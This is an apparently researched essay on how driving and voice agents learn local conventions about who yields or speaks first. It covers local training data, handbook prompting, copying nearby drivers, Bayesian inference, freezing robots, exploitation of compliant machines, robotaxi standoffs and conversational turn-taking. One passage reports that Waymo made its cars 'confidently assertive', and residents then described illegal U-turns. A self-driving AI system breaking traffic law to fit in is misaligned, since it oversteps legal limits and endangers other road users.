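People who move to another town usually learn its driving habits by asking, by watching and from other drivers' reactions to their mistakes. An agent has similar options. Its engineers can retrain it on local driving or give it written guidance. Once there, it can copy the people around it or infer the convention from the encounters it sees. Retraining takes the most preparation and inference the least, but to infer a convention, the agent must already have some idea of which ones are possible.

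### More local driving data

Wayve, a London company, trains one driving model for use in many countries. In March 2025 it reported on taking the model from Britain to the United States. According to its press release, published by Automotive World as *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, 500 hours of US driving data collected over eight weeks brought the model close to its British performance. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, the model drove poorly at first, then improved fivefold after 100 hours and 40-fold after another 400. It got better at four-way stops, right turns on red and merging from short on-ramps. In Germany, before any tuning on German data, it performed three times as well as it had when it first arrived in the US.

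Wayve's figures, reported by EVMagz, show that performance in Japan doubled within a month with only 1% local data, and that after three months Japanese data made up 2% of the training data for a new global model. Wayve measured performance on an internal metric, according to UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan*. It is hard to tell from these percentages how much driving was involved. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes a tour of 90 cities using one model, with human supervision and without retraining. The company had no earlier data from 14% of the cities.

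These are general driving scores, and none isolates yielding. Suppose 2% of the model's failures when it reached the US were at narrow gaps. If the score counts failures, the model could have improved 40-fold without getting any better at narrow gaps. In a September 2026 story in The Irish Times, London cab driver Phil Farrelly described a failure that could be overlooked in such a score. He said two autonomous cars, from companies he didn't name, met face to face on a one-lane road near Tower Bridge and stayed there until their safety drivers took over.

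Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has relied on local professional drivers. In London, according to Waymo (2026), they drove its cars for tens of thousands of miles, and the company then trained its software in a simulated version of the city. By April 2026 the software was driving there with specialists behind the wheel. In Tokyo, drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu began collecting data on wide and narrow streets in April 2025, a Nihon Kotsu director said at a Waymo briefing in March 2026. The drivers later supervised the cars as they drove themselves. Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* sets out plans for driverless rides that year, if regulators approve. Recordings of local taxi drivers should contain many local habits, but Waymo has given no figures on how often its cars yield when a local driver would.

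More data also won't help if the model's input doesn't show which town it is in, as with the pooled records earlier. Cameras can pick up road signs and the side of the road people drive on, which is probably enough to identify a country, but two neighbouring towns with opposite customs about who goes first on a hill may look the same.

### Written local guidance

Guidance in words is much easier to collect than driving data. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents LLaDA, which uses a language model to adapt a driving plan to local rules without retraining. It takes as text the plan, the local driver handbook, and descriptions of the scene and of anything unexpected, such as a honk. GPT-4 picks out one or two keywords from the plan and the unexpected event. The system finds the handbook paragraphs that contain them, and GPT-4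 uses those paragraphs to rewrite the plan. If a car in New York plans to turn right on red and the cross traffic honks, LLaDA cancels the turn. For a Californian who keeps getting honked at in the left lane of a German motorway, it recommends moving right.

Li and colleagues asked 24 people to rate the advice in eight situations, with the relevant law in front of them. They judged that the advice strictly followed the law in about 70% of ratings, and that it was very or extremely helpful in 83%. The effect on driving was much smaller. The researchers tested a planner trained on recordings from Singapore on recordings from Boston, where people drive on the other side of the road. With LLaDA, its average distance from the human driver's path fell from 0.63 metres to 0.62, and its collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%. Differences this small may be due to chance. The planner was already fairly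 close to the human path without any guidance, so local rules can have mattered in only a few of these three-second plans.

An agent also can't rely on a handbook to learn unwritten conventions. New Zealand's Road Code doesn't cover the uphill rule that instructors there teach, and Pennsylvania's written law wouldn't prepare a self-driving car for a Pittsburgh left. Engineers could ask local drivers for a page of customs to add, but the drivers would probably leave out some they take for granted. LLaDA is also meant for tourists, who have a similar problem because they have to notice something odd before they can ask about it.

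LLaDA was too slow to run while a car was driving, and the language models in the 2026 crossing game were still too slow to play it live. Speed matters less for conventions than for most driving decisions. The custom on a hill doesn't change from one second to the next, so a car could look it up once on arrival and keep it as a starting assumption.

It is uncertain whether a car would then drive differently. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, reviewed about 400 publications and noted that prompts about context can change how language-model agents drive in simulation. They leave open whether prompting a model to adapt to a local culture also works in real driving, especially where its training data contain little about local norms. Training data probably contain little about small towns with their own habits.

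### Copying the drivers nearby

Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, proposed that if all the drivers around a car are doing the same thing, the car should do it too, even if it has no idea why. Their car looks at how other cars' positions and directions change. It compares itself with three groups: cars in its lane, cars nearby on the road, and cars that have passed through the spot where it is now. It then chooses the plan with the highest value of

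own reward − β × Σ (distance from the group's average ÷ variance within the group),

where the sum covers every group and every feature of movement, and β sets how much conformity counts. Because of the division by the variance, the car copies only what the others agree on. If it is 1 unit away from the average, the penalty is 10β when the variance is 0.1 but only 0.5β when the variance is 2. On a highway where everyone drives fast but people change lanes in different ways, it copies the speed and ignores the lane changes.

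In a simple simulator, the car swerved around a stalled vehicle that it couldn't detect, because the cars ahead had swerved there. It also made way for an ambulance without knowing the rule. But it sped up when everyone else was over the limit, and it took the wrong exit because three cars in front of it had left the highway.

Landolfi and Dragan showed people videos of this car and an ordinary one in all four situations. Most preferred the copying car, but this may have been because the ordinary one crashed into the stalled vehicle. The researchers therefore ran a second study without that scene. In that study, 83% would rather ride in the copying car and 91% would rather share the road with it, even though it still took the wrong exit. Each study had only about 12 participants, and none of them experienced the detour as passengers.

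Copying others is less useful for settling who goes first, because the right action depends on your role. In a town where uphill traffic goes first, a climbing car should copy other climbing cars and do the opposite of descending ones. Both pass through the same narrow gap, so engineers would have to split Landolfi and Dragan's groups by direction. Timing also matters, because a descending driver who waited for the car in front of you may not wait for you.

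The advantage of copying is that nobody has to list the possible rules in advance. Landolfi and Dragan considered having the car infer the reason for other drivers' behaviour, but doubted that anyone could list every possible reason. A car can't infer the ambulance rule if it isn't on the list, however many drivers it sees pull over. Priority on a hill is easier to infer because there are only two main possibilities.

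### Inferring the convention on the hill street

Suppose an agent arrives in a town where uphill-first and downhill-first seem equally likely, and people follow the local convention 90% of the time. The agent is driving uphill. Let *b* be its belief that the town is uphill-first. The descending driver will then go with probability

0.1*b* + 0.9(1 − *b*) = 0.9 − 0.8*b*.

With the payoffs from the hill street, going is the better choice only if this probability is below 2/13. The agent should therefore claim priority only if

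0.9 − 0.8*b* < 2/13, so *b* > 0.933.

Now the agent sees a descending driver wait for another car. This is nine times as likely in an uphill-first town as in a downhill-first one, so by Bayes' theorem the odds that the town is uphill-first rise from 1:1 to 9:1. A second such driver raises them to 81:1.

| Descending drivers seen waiting | Belief in uphill-first | Average payoff from going | Average payoff from yielding |
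|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −4.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 90% | −0.16 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.68 | 0.11 |

An agent that copied the first climbing driver it saw would do slightly worse than one that waited to see another. If the first two observations agree, the agent should act on them. A driver who does the opposite cancels one observation, so in general the agent should wait until it has two more observations for one convention than for the other. That takes about 2.4 observations on average, and the agent picks the wrong convention about 1.2% of the time.

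Written guidance or earlier training can reduce the number of observations an agent needs by one. If either makes the agent at least 61% confident before it arrives that uphill traffic goes first, seeing one driver wait is enough. This is probably the best use of a local guide that may be out of date, since the agent can still revise that belief if drivers don't behave as expected.

The agent has to be careful about what it counts as an observation. If it pulls in early, the other driver will probably come through whatever the local custom is, so an agent that usually yields learns little from its own encounters. It learns more from watching two other cars meet. Those drivers also react to each other, so one going and the other waiting should count as roughly one observation, not two.

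### Changing course during the encounter

The 93% threshold depends on a crash penalty of only 10. If the penalty is more than 17, the agent should go only if the other driver is less than 10% likely to go. Since 10% of drivers break the convention even in a town the agent knows well, the agent also needs evidence about the driver in front of it, however long it has watched the town.

An agent can get this evidence as it approaches. Suppose that drivers who plan to yield slow down early 80% of the time, while drivers who plan to go first slow down early 10% of the time. An agent that knows nothing about the local custom starts by assuming a 50% chance that the other driver will go first. Once it sees the car slow down early, that chance falls to 11%, which is low enough for the agent to go first under the original payoffs. If it had also seen one descending driver wait in that town before,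 the chance would fall below 3%.

The agent can also start to claim priority and brake if the other car keeps coming. If a failed claim then has a payoff of -2 instead of -10, the agent should go when the other driver is less than 40% likely to go, which requires only 62.5% confidence in uphill-first. Waiting also becomes a better option, because the agent can set off again if both cars stop. If the payoff in that case is 1 instead of 0, the required confidence rises to 81%. One observation is enough to reach either level.

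This works only if the agent can still stop before the gap and the other driver can tell what it is doing. A car that keeps starting and braking may be safe by its own calculations and still cause the confusion that Brown saw at four-way stops. It would do better to approach slowly and, if it has to give way, pull in once and stay there.

Hu and colleagues likewise want agents to update their beliefs about unfamiliar road users after a few observations while keeping cautious safety margins. A language model might do this from examples in its prompt, but they note that nobody has tested whether it would be reliable enough in dangerous traffic. They expect quicker progress from combining learned predictions with fixed safety rules. On the hill street, the agent could use its belief about the custom to choose how confidently to approach, but a separate rule would stop it from entering an occupied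 gap.

### Visitors, borders and different times of day

Some of the drivers an agent meets will also be visitors, and any who keep to the opposite convention from home make the local one less reliable. Once such visitors make up more than about 7% of drivers, a descending driver goes more than 2/13 of the time, even in a town the agent knows is uphill-first. With the original payoffs, the agent should then never claim priority based on the custom alone. A foreign number plate would be a reason to wait for a clearer signal. Many visitors probably drive cautiously and yield to everyone, which makes going safer but causes more standoffs if the agent yields too.

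An agent should also become less confident when it enters another locale. Suppose it is 98.8% sure that one town is uphill-first, and there is a 10% chance that the next town does the opposite. Its confidence there is only 89%, so it should go back to yielding until it sees one more descending driver wait. Even a 6% chance of a change would bring its confidence below the threshold. The agent may not know where the custom changes, since that boundary needn't match the one on the map. If a few drivers in a row surprise it, it has good reason to suspect that it has crossed a boundary.

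Habits can also vary within a town. In Koopman's *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, Waymo's product chief, Saswat Panigrahi, gives the example of a pub where passengers want to get out at the door at some times of day and a block away at others. Priority could vary similarly if drivers on a school street let the side with more cars go first at half past eight but gave priority according to the slope for the rest of the day.

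An agent would do better to start with the town's usual convention on every street, and learn a separate one only where drivers repeatedly depart from it. Learning each street and period of the day separately would take too long. With 50 narrow streets and three periods, the agent would need at least 300 observations to get two for each combination. An agent that starts with the usual convention would still get the first few encounters on an unusual street wrong, so it should approach any new street slowly enough to stop.

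## What happens when an agent gives way too often, or too rarely?

A car that doesn't know the local custom should be ready to stop. But if it stops for everyone, it may hardly move, and people who learn its habits can take advantage of it. A car that seldom gives way frightens other drivers, and may meet another car that also seldom gives way.

### Robots that freeze

A robot can get stuck even when there is a safe way through. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studies this *freezing robot problem* in crowds. When the surroundings are complex enough, the robot's planner judges every forward path unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

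Such planners predict where each person will walk, then look for a path that avoids everyone. The further ahead they predict, the less certain they are, so each person blocks a larger patch of floor. In a dense crowd, the patches soon cover everything in front of the robot. Trautman and Krause found, however, that the forecasts and their uncertainty have little to do with the problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also argues that a robot that knew everyone's exact path could still freeze if it had no model of cooperation.

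Suppose two people are walking towards a robot with 60 cm between them, and the robot needs 80 cm to pass. Even if it predicts perfectly how they would walk if it weren't there, the gap is 20 cm too narrow, so it stops. In practice each of them would probably step 10 cm aside.

The remedy is to predict the robot's path and the people's paths together. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, describes an early version. The planner multiplies its separate forecasts for the robot and a person by

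ψ = Π (1 − e^(−*d*²/2γ)),

where *d* is the distance between them at each moment and γ sets how much room they try to leave. This factor is 0 if the two paths meet and close to 1 if they stay well apart. Pairs of paths in which both parties turn slightly aside therefore become more probable than pairs in which both walk straight on. The robot picks the most probable pair and follows its own half.

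Trautman, Ma and colleagues completed 488 runs in dense crowds for *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. At nearly one person per square metre, their cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Such planners are known for excessive caution, but Trautman explains that ignoring cooperation can make a robot freeze when it expects too little cooperation or push into people when it expects too much.

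A car on the hill street makes the same mistake if it assumes that oncoming drivers will never pull in. It then has to wait for a natural gap in the traffic. If it needs eight seconds to get through, and oncoming cars arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, its average wait is (e^(8λ) − 1 − 8λ)/λ seconds.

| Oncoming traffic | Average wait |
|---|---|
| One car every 10 seconds | 4 seconds |
| One car every 4 seconds | 18 seconds |
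| One car every 2 seconds | 99 seconds |

When traffic is five times as heavy, the wait is more than 20 times as long. A habit of giving way that causes little delay on a quiet street can therefore block a busy one. Riders interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) found robotaxis overly cautious and easy to cut off. One said that drivers in Wuhan won't necessarily yield, and another recalled a robotaxi that stood still for more than half an hour.

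### When people know that a car will stop

The freezing robot underestimates how readily people make room. But people may stop making room once they know a machine will always stop for them. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses this with game theory. Pedestrians who step out in front of a human driver know the driver doesn't want to hit them, but might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car that always stops removes that risk. Pedestrians then have priority wherever they cross, whatever the law or the local custom.

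Suppose that stepping out now saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and that being hit would be as bad as losing 10 million seconds. Stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in a million. So even a tiny doubt that the driver will stop keeps people on the pavement, but they will step out in front of a car if they are certain it will stop.

UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes Millard-Ball comparing the passenger's experience to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". He thought planners could either fence off the roadway and enforce jaywalking laws, or give busy streets over to pedestrians and move drop-offs to the edge of the district.

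Pedestrians can rely on a driverless car to yield only if it has room to stop. A car travelling at 50 km/h that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 17 metres. It cannot stop in time for someone who steps out closer than that, even if it is designed to yield. At 30 km/h it needs only about 7 metres, so pedestrians could take over slow streets most easily. They would also have to recognise the driverless cars, because a human driver in the same line of traffic might not yield.

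### Do people exploit compliant machines?

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared how people treat cooperative humans and cooperative machines. In nine online experiments, nearly 2,000 participants played a game once, for small sums, with either a person or an AI. In the first four, the researchers told participants that the AI was being developed to reason much as people do, and the AI cooperated as often as people had.

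In Chicken, one of the games, two players who both hold back get 70 points each. If only one holds back, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100. If neither does, both get nothing. 69% of participants held back against a person, compared with 56% against an AI. Distrust doesn't explain the difference, since 67% expected a person to hold back and 70% expected an AI to.

The gap was wider when people knew that their partner had trusted them. In the Trust game, the first player can either take a safe 30 points for each player or let the second player decide. The second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for their partner. Three-quarters of second players shared with a person, but a third shared with an AI. In another game, the Stag Hunt, players would have lost points by letting down a cooperative partner, and they cooperated with the AI almost as often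 as with people (80% and 86%). The players who kept the 100 points in the Trust game therefore seem to have wanted the extra money rather than to beat the AI.

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and reused the American results. The second game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The table shows the percentage who cooperated.

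| | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75 | 34 | 66 | 56 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49 | 36 | 41 | 42 |

Participants in Japan who exploited an AI also felt guiltier about it, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States. By Karpus and colleagues' own calculation, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed, so their description of the exploitation of machines as absent in Japan is too strong. There is better evidence that Japanese participants exploited the AI *less* than Americans did in the Trust game, but the difference in the prisoner's dilemma may be due to chance.

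The 2025 study gives the example of two cars meeting where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. Karpus and colleagues expect driverless taxis to catch on in Tokyo before New York if the results hold outside the laboratory. The results may not carry over so directly, because the AI's points went to nobody, while a robotaxi may have a passenger who is late for work. The games also had no crashes. In the Chicken game, a player who cares only about points should push ahead if the other is more than 40% likely to hold back. Participants could therefore gain points by exploiting an AI that *usually* gave way. A driver who risks a crash, as on the hill street, needs to be nearly certain that the other car will stop, so the results are most relevant to cars known to stop every time.

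Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for signs that human drivers exploit autonomous cars on American roads. They compared 706 times a human driver cut in front of a Waymo with 3,172 times one cut in front of another human-driven car nearby. The median gap was 7.6 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.6 metres in front of the human-driven cars. The difference was nearly as large when the cars being cut off were travelling at similar speeds.

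This could be exploitation, but the data fit other explanations too. Cars that cut in front of a Waymo were typically about 7 km/h faster than it was, compared with 4 km/h for the other pairs. A faster car pulls away after merging, so it needs less room. Very tight cut-ins, with less than 5 metres to spare, were also rarer in front of the Waymo (9% against 14%), and a driver exploiting the car would presumably take those gaps too. Alhuraish and colleagues add that Waymo's habit of leaving a long gap ahead may affect where people merge. The recordings come from a dataset first published in 2021, so they show older and more cautious cars than today's.

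### Giving way most of the time

If people exploit machines because machines always give way, a machine might do better by being slightly less predictable. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 people play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner and a short chat each round before choosing. Some played with people and others with language-model agents, and they knew which. People cooperated less with an agent that always cooperated than they did with other people. They cooperated about as much with a "fair" agent, which weighed the common interest but slightly favoured its own, as with people, even though it sometimes broke its promises. The agents differed in their messages as well as their choices, so the broken promises may not explain why people cooperated more with the fair agent.

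*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tried deliberate unpredictability with a real vehicle. Its model, Sequential Chicken, treats an approach as a series of small games. Every half second, the vehicle chooses at random between full and half speed. The closer the vehicle and pedestrian get, the more likely each is to yield, but neither ever becomes certain to. As soon as one slows and the other doesn't, the one that kept its speed passes first.

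Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of the vehicle 20 times. When the two were on course to arrive together, the pedestrian won 57% of the contests and the vehicle 43%. The pedestrians' yielding fitted the model well, but only if they considered a clash about as bad as losing three seconds. That makes sense, because the vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second and carried an operator who could stop it. Three people deliberately walked into its path to test the operator. The trial shows that people will negotiate with a randomising vehicle, but Soni and Fox didn't compare it with one that always yields, so the trial doesn't show that randomising protects the vehicle. On a real street, a car could randomise when it slows and still always stop for someone in its path.

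### A car that responds to the other driver

Human drivers mostly avoid both extremes by reacting to each other. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a self-driving car that did the same. Fifty New Yorkers drove in virtual reality through four kinds of junction without traffic lights, and each met three versions of the car. One had learned from recordings of pairs of human drivers and kept updating its decision about whether to go during the encounter. Whatever the participant did, the "Yield" car slowed down and the "NonYield" car drove straight through.

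Participants found the responsive car the most relaxing and the least stressful, and the NonYield car the worst on both counts. Of the 34 people who commented on the NonYield car, 20 called it aggressive and 15 reckless. But it made participants no more hesitant than the responsive car did, because they could see at once that it was going first. The Yield car made them the most hesitant.

The name "Yield" is misleading, though. The car slowed, then approached the junction at a constant low speed and drove through it. One participant called this "pushy aggressive", and another couldn't tell whether the car would wait. So the study doesn't show that people dislike a car that clearly gives way. A car that stopped before the junction and waited might have scored much better. The responsive car was also the only one trained on human driving, so its familiar way of moving may have helped as much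 as its responsiveness did.

When asked what decides who yields, 46 of the 50 drivers mentioned the order of arrival, and only four mentioned the written rule of yielding to the car on the right. A car that strictly followed the written rule would have surprised most of them.

### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

One participant in the New York study recalled meeting Waymos on San Francisco's hills, where both cars would stop and wait for up to 30 seconds, and gestures were no use. By 2025 Waymo had changed its approach. The company told Bindley that it had made the cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive ones wouldn't have let it expand on the city's busy streets. Residents who had grown used to very polite cars now described quick starts and illegal U-turns. (Whether a car should ever break the law to fit in is a separate question.)

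Such complaints show that people noticed the change, but they don't show whether the cars now yield too rarely. Drivers are more likely to remember a car that pushes in than one that takes its turn smoothly. In the virtual-reality study, participants hardly commented on the responsive car unless the researchers asked.

Crash records can show whether the whole fleet crashes less often than human drivers on similar roads, but they are much less useful for judging a change in driving style. Suppose the cars had one injury crash per million miles before the change, and driving more assertively raised that rate by 20%. In 20 million miles before the change and 20 million after, you would expect 20 crashes and then 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, Waymo would need about 430 million miles before the change and as many after it.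 By then, the company would also have updated its software many times and moved into new cities, so nobody could tell which change was responsible.

Crash records also leave out much of what matters to other people, such as a driver braking hard to let the car in or a pedestrian stepping back onto the kerb. Assertive driving may prevent some crashes, for instance when the driver behind expects the car to go. Waymo could learn more by running both styles in the same city during the same weeks and counting how often other road users have to brake hard or give up a turn that local custom gives them.

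### Three robotaxis on a narrow street

In October 2026, passers-by in Austin, Texas, filmed three driverless taxis blocking one another: a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a Zoox. Herger (2026) posted the video in *First Robotaxi Triell* and called it the first three-way showdown on film. 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) adds that parked cars lined both sides of the street and that the Waymo and the Zoox had met head-on. According to the person filming, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab backed up to make room, but they were still stuck after several moves back and forth.

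The details come from a bystander, and neither report explains how the standoff ended or what each car's software was trying to do, but three competent policies could have produced it. Each company trains its own cars, and according to the Chinese report, cars from different companies can't exchange messages. Edging forward works well against human drivers who back off, and backing up works if the other driver then comes through promptly. When cars with these habits meet, one can end up waiting for a clearer offer while another waits for it to move. Copies of a single policy would at least share the same rules, although they would still need some difference between them to take separate roles. These cars differed in many ways, but they had no shared rule for which difference should decide who goes first.

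Some jams between robotaxis start with a driving error rather than a dispute over priority. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a November incident, also in Austin, in which a Waymo turned into the wrong lane and trapped a Cybercab between itself and a second Waymo. A convention about who goes first wouldn't have prevented that mistake, though it might have helped the cars clear the jam.

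Standoffs like this will probably become more common. If robotaxis grow from 1% to 5% of traffic, two of them will meet about 25 times as often.

One remedy is for each stopped car to wait a random time between 0 and *D* seconds, and to keep waiting if it sees another car set off first. Computers on early Ethernet networks used a similar method when two tried to send data at once. If a car needs *r* seconds to notice that another has moved, the chance that *n* cars avoid a false start is (1 − *r*/*D*)^*n*. With *r* at half a second and *D* at five seconds, two cars succeed at the first attempt 81% of the time and three cars 73% of the time. A longer *D* means fewer false starts but more waiting. The companies would only have to agree that a car waits when it sees another set off, not on who goes first. But to human drivers nearby, the false starts would look like the dithering that Brown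 saw at four-way stops.

A fixed tie-break avoids the dithering if every car applies the same rule to the same facts. "The closer car goes first" is risky when the distances are similar. If the error in each car's estimate is typically as large as the true difference, the two cars disagree on which is closer roughly 27% of the time, and in half of those cases both go. Compass direction is harder to get wrong, so the rule could give priority to the car heading further north, but no human driver would know that rule. Where a town already has a convention, such as uphill-first, the cars should follow it and keep the artificial rule for when two robot cars meet and the local custom doesn't settle who goes first.

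Vehicles could use messages to settle the order before anyone stops, and to report things the cameras can't see, such as a third car waiting around the bend. All the companies would need a common format and a reason to believe one another. As with a driver's wave, an offer to wait is more believable than a claim to go. It is also safer, because if "I'll wait" gets lost, both cars wait and lose a few seconds, but if a claim to go gets lost, the other car could take silence for consent and drive into the gap at the same time. Messages don't help with human drivers or unequipped cars, so a car that has them still needs to know the local custom.

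Choosing who goes first may not be enough on a street as tight as the one in Austin, because the chosen car can move only if another gets out of its way. The cars also need a rule about who reverses. California's hill rule requires the descending driver to reverse, but on a flat street it makes more sense for the car nearest a free space to do so, unless another car is behind it.

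## When should a voice agent speak, wait or stop talking?

Only one person on a phone call can hold *the floor*, the right to speak, at a time, just as only one car can use the gap on the hill street. But talking at once does much less damage than a collision. If the payoff when both go is −1 instead of −10, going is the better choice whenever the other party is less than 50% likely to go, compared with about 15% on the road. A voice agent can therefore start speaking on a guess, as people do, as long as it stops quickly when the guess is wrong.

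### Who gets the floor

The standard account of how people share the floor is by Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*. They worked from tape recordings of natural conversations and divided speech into units, each of which may be a sentence, a phrase or a single word. The floor can change hands at the end of a unit, where three rules apply in order:

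1. If the speaker has chosen who goes next, for instance by asking someone a question, that person has the right and the duty to speak.
2. Otherwise anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the speaker may go on, and the rules apply again at the end of the next unit.

The second rule resembles the "first come, first served" custom at Sugden's bridge, and it helps explain why people often overlap. Anyone who wants the turn has a reason to start as early as possible, so two people may start together. A listener may also start answering when "What's your name again" seems finished, just as the speaker adds "please, sir". These overlaps are short because they happen where the speaker was about to stop.

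Sacks and colleagues reported that the rules also fitted recordings in Thai and a New Guinea creole, but said only more recordings could show how widely the rules hold. The later comparison of ten languages supports the rules.

### Why listeners have to predict the end of a turn

The gap between two speakers is typically about 200 milliseconds, but Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, point out that people need over 600 milliseconds to produce speech. According to *Breathing for answering*, people need about 1.5 seconds to start a simple sentence describing a picture, and at least 210 milliseconds to produce even a rehearsed syllable.

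Someone who waited for silence before planning a reply would nearly always be late, so people must start planning while the other person is still talking and predict when the turn will end from its grammar, meaning and intonation. A noticeable delay can also sound like disagreement or refusal, as *The Timing of Utterance Planning in Task-Oriented Dialogue* notes, so a voice agent that needs two seconds to process a request may seem reluctant to help.

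### Pauses, backchannels and interruptions

A *pause* is a silence within one person's turn. The speaker means to go on, so the agent should wait. A *backchannel* is a short response, such as "mm-hm", that shows someone is listening without trying to take over the turn. If the agent is speaking when it hears one, it should keep talking. An *interruption* is an attempt to take over the turn, and the agent should usually stop. Some overlapping speech is helpful, as when a listener supplies a name the speaker is struggling to remember.

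Software often distinguishes backchannels from interruptions by their timing. *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice models in English and Japanese, counts any stretch of speech of up to 0.8 seconds as a backchannel. It counts a longer turn as an interruption if the new speaker starts more than 0.4 seconds before the other finishes. These definitions make it easy to label hours of recordings, but they could count a helpful suggestion as an interruption. They would also count a quick "No, stop!" as a backchannel, so an agent that relied on length alone would talk over the person telling it to stop.

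The difference matters more where backchannels are frequent. *Multilingual Turn-taking Prediction Using Voice Activity Projection* (Inoue, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found them most common in Japanese, followed by English and then Chinese. An agent that stopped for every backchannel would often break off mid-sentence in Japanese.

### Timers, predictors and full-duplex models

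The simplest voice agents use a *silence timer*, which treats the user's turn as over after a fixed silence, typically about one second. Engineers set the length, and the timer needs no training. But Inoue and colleagues explain that silences within turns tend to be longer than silences between turns, so no setting works well.

Suppose a user's pauses average 0.6 seconds and their lengths follow an exponential distribution. An agent that replies after one second of silence interrupts e^(−1/0.6), or 19%, of the pauses. If the user pauses three times per turn, the agent interrupts almost half of the turns. To interrupt only 2% of pauses, it would have to wait 2.3 seconds before every reply.

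A *voice activity projection* model predicts who will be speaking over the next two seconds. It takes up to 20 seconds of sound from both speakers and updates its forecast 50 times a second. The forecast divides the two seconds into four intervals, and each person can be either speaking or silent in each interval. These eight yes-or-no values have 2⁸, or 256, possible patterns. The model gives each pattern a probability, and training uses the same loss as imitation learning, with the pattern that followed as the right answer.

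The forecast can also distinguish an upcoming backchannel, such as "mm-hm", from a full turn. If the listener is likely to speak within 0.6 seconds but unlikely to be speaking after that, the model is probably predicting a backchannel.

A *full-duplex model* can listen while it speaks. Moshi, a widely used open model, combines a language model with an audio codec, which turns sound into tokens and back. It handles the user's speech, its own speech and its own text as parallel streams. Every 80 milliseconds, it takes in a slice of the user's audio and produces a slice of its own, which may be silence. It learns both what to say and when to speak by predicting tokens in conversations.

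Reinforcement learning can then improve the timing. In Fukuda and colleagues' English conversations, the original Moshi took 73% of the turns it should have, after an average delay of 1.60 seconds. A version with further reinforcement learning took 96%, after an average of 0.58 seconds. Both versions spoke during only a quarter of users' pauses.

Full-duplex models are now in consumer products. Sweezy's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched one for ChatGPT in July. According to Bonifacic's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* (2026), it acknowledges users as they speak and slows down on request. Another, Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, came out on 30 November. 凤凰网科技's *千问Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live发布* (2026) reports that it takes the turn 99% of the time when the user hands it over, and continues what it was saying through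 97% of backchannels. The 99% is less impressive by itself, because a model that answered every silence immediately would score 100%.

### Carrying one language's timing into another

A timer set for one language keeps the same setting in another unless someone changes it. Models that learn timing from recordings also carry it over, but this is harder to see. Inoue and colleagues trained separate voice activity models on about 92 hours each of English, Mandarin and Japanese, then tested whether each model could tell, early in a silence, if the same person would go on or the other would start.

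Guessing would score 50%. The English model scored 80% on English, 69% on Mandarin and 59% on Japanese, while the Japanese model scored 74% on Japanese. A model trained on all three languages scored 77% on English, 85% on Mandarin and 77% on Japanese. It had also learned to recognise the language, and identified it almost perfectly when the researchers trained it to do so. It could therefore distinguish which convention applied, unlike the driving policy trained on two towns' pooled records.

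Part of the drop between languages comes from the type of conversation recorded. The English and Mandarin recordings are telephone conversations, while the Japanese ones are simulated travel consultations by video call. The other person spoke next after 10% of the silences in the English test and 43% of those in the Japanese test. A model trained on the English calls would learn to expect the same speaker to continue, and would probably do badly at an English-speaking travel agency too.

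There is some evidence that the cues themselves differ between languages. When Inoue and colleagues flattened the pitch of the voice, the multilingual model's accuracy fell by about 2 points in Mandarin and Japanese but hardly changed in English. An agent that learned from English to ignore pitch would miss a useful cue in the other two languages.

Full-duplex models can carry over timing in a similar way. Both Japanese models in Fukuda and colleagues' tests, J-Moshi and LLM-jp-Moshi, are versions of Moshi that developers fine-tuned on Japanese conversations. If the fine-tuning recordings are few or unusual, some of the English timing may survive. *Reference-Guided Turn-Taking Style Transfer for Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models* (2026) describes a way to adjust a trained model towards one person's style using a five-minute recording. Its reference speakers all speak English, so it doesn't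 test whether the adjustment works across languages.

### When is silence the right answer?

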